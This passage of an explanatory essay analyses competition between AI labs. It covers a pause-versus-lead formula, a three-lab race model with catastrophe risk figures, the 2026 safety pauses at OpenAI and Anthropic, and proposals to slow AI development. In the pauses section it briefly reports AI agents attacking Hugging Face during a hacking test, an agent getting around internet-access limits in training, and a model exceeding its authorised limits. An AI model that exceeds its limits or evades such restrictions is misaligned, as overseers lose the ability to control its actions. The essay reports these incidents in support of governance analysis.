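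These conditions make the clause narrower than it first sounds. But both companies have reserved the right to be less careful when a close rival is careless, and each may judge the other's safeguards worse than its own.

### How many months of safety a lead can buy

Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead and stops improving its models for *S* months to work on safety. If its nearest rival also stops, for *R* months, then:

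new lead = L − S + R

If the rival doesn't stop, a developer that leads by *L* months can spend at most *L* months on safety without losing first place. With a six-month lead, it can spend three months fixing a dangerous flaw and still be three months ahead. With a one-month lead, the same work leaves it two months behind. If both companies stop for three months, neither loses its place.

Anthropic's clause allows less time than this, because it lets the company stop delaying before its lead is gone. If Anthropic considered two months the smallest significant lead, a four-month lead would commit it to at most two months of delay.

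The formula limits what a developer can do if it insists on staying first. A company that would accept second place for a while can take longer, so how cautious it is also depends on how much it would lose by coming second.

### Three labs in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tried to measure how much this competition speeds up development. In the model, three equal labs begin with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and a fixed share, which it chooses, to make its models more capable. It uses the rest to serve customers.

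Going slower gives safety research more time, and an extra year cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a racing lab's expected payoff, with 0.25% coming from receiving the payoff sooner and 2.5% from a better chance at the prize. If one lab delays alone, the total danger falls by only a third as much as if all three labs delayed. A lab will therefore accept another month alone only if a joint month of delay would cut the danger, measured as accumulated hazard, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is enough, because no lab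 can lose the prize by waiting.

| | Computing spent on making models more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

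Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, each lab would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would be more than the lab's entire original supply.

Removing the reward for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule brings. If each lab first has to count all the danger its speed adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterward brings only 39% of the total improvement. The average of these two shares is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

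Restraint by one lab helps much less than a common rule, because the other labs slow down only partially. The race is also faster with more labs. With two labs, takeoff lasts almost 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81%.

Gan also considers labs that publish every discovery at once. No lab can then get ahead, so all three slow to the pace of the common rule. This argument for openness is unusual because open-weight models give attackers abilities that a developer can't take back. Gan cautions that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

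### What the model assumes

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The model leaves out the money labs earn from customers during takeoff and treats the danger as over once takeoff ends.

A more basic problem is that Gan assumed how fast the labs race, then chose the strength of the competition to match, so the model can't show that competition makes real companies hurry. They might instead hurry because they think the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, labs in the model would race at least as fast as Gan assumed even if speed did not affect who won the prize.

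Gan's model also assumes that the labs are equal, so none has a lead it could give up for safety. In the earlier race model behind the Windfall Clause calculations, a larger lead makes the leader safer. Gan's model is more useful for judging rivals that are almost level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026.

### When the prize is smaller

*Against racing to AGI* is mainly about states. It describes the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both raced. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

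The paper argues that this view underestimates the dangers of racing and may overestimate the prize. The losers may eventually catch up if the winner can't dominate them, which makes losing much less frightening. Suppose a side that races alone gets 2.8 instead of 4, because racing is dangerous and the prize is small, and the side that waits gets 2.5 instead of 0. Waiting is then better whatever the other side does. These payoffs are only illustrative, but they show that the incentive to race depends on the winner gaining a lot or the loser losing a lot.

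For Gan's labs, too, halving how much an early arrival changes the odds lengthens takeoff to about 29 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value would do the same, because the pace of the race depends on the product of the two. Close rivals may therefore reduce the reward for racing while increasing the fear of falling behind.

This argument is weaker for companies than for states. A company can race to win next quarter's customers even if it has no hope of dominating anyone, and repeatedly being first can be very profitable even when each lead is short.

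### Pauses between close rivals

If short leads always ruled out caution, neither company would have paused in 2026. Both did.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

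In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

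Anthropic announced another delay on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the delay as a pause in general releases of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Dario Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

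By the simple formula, Anthropic had almost no lead to use up by pausing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's best model on Epoch's index within eight days. If OpenAI didn't slow down, a six-week delay could put Anthropic about six weeks behind.

The companies could afford these pauses partly because they were short and both companies kept selling their existing models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before its November announcement. Customers had a newer Astra than the September model by mid-November, at most about seven weeks after OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. Demand also exceeded the supply of computing power, so a company could use some of the chips that a pause freed to serve customers.

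The summer pauses also overlapped, and when both companies stop for similar lengths of time, their relative positions barely change, even without an agreement. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its authorised limits is a bad product and could expose the company to lawsuits. Some of this caution therefore set the companies back less than the length of the pauses suggests.

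Anthropic's shares rose about 7% in November when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is only weak evidence that a newly listed company can delay without frightening its shareholders.

OpenAI paused in response to things that had already gone wrong. Amodei said no incident had triggered Anthropic's November delay, which makes it better evidence that a company with a close rival will slow down before something goes wrong. None of these pauses shows what either company would do if a safety problem took a year to solve and its rival kept going.

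### The call for a common pace

In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must improve its models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried about AI that helps build its successors and about the attack on Hugging Face. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) quotes his view that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

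He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate on the speed of AI development, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither pledge limits how fast a company can move, though evaluators could make it easier to check whether companies comply with a later limit.

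Critics can fairly ask whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and customers would go without better models while the companies kept their positions. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

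Gan's results don't refute the cartel charge. The common rule in the model maximises the labs' joint payoff, as a cartel would try to do, and leaves out what customers lose by waiting. But it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs, which is a reason to go even slower. A government could weigh both harms, and it could bind companies that would not join a voluntary agreement.

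The US government has so far let the companies decide how fast to develop AI. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. In the model, even requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, though his government agreed to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

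In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation to require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His critics wanted to go further, and Nolan reports that over 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

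Amodei proposed a legal limit that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own. If a full round of AI-assisted improvement takes three months and the wait is added on, each round would take five or six months under the legal limit and about three and a half under Anthropic's trial.
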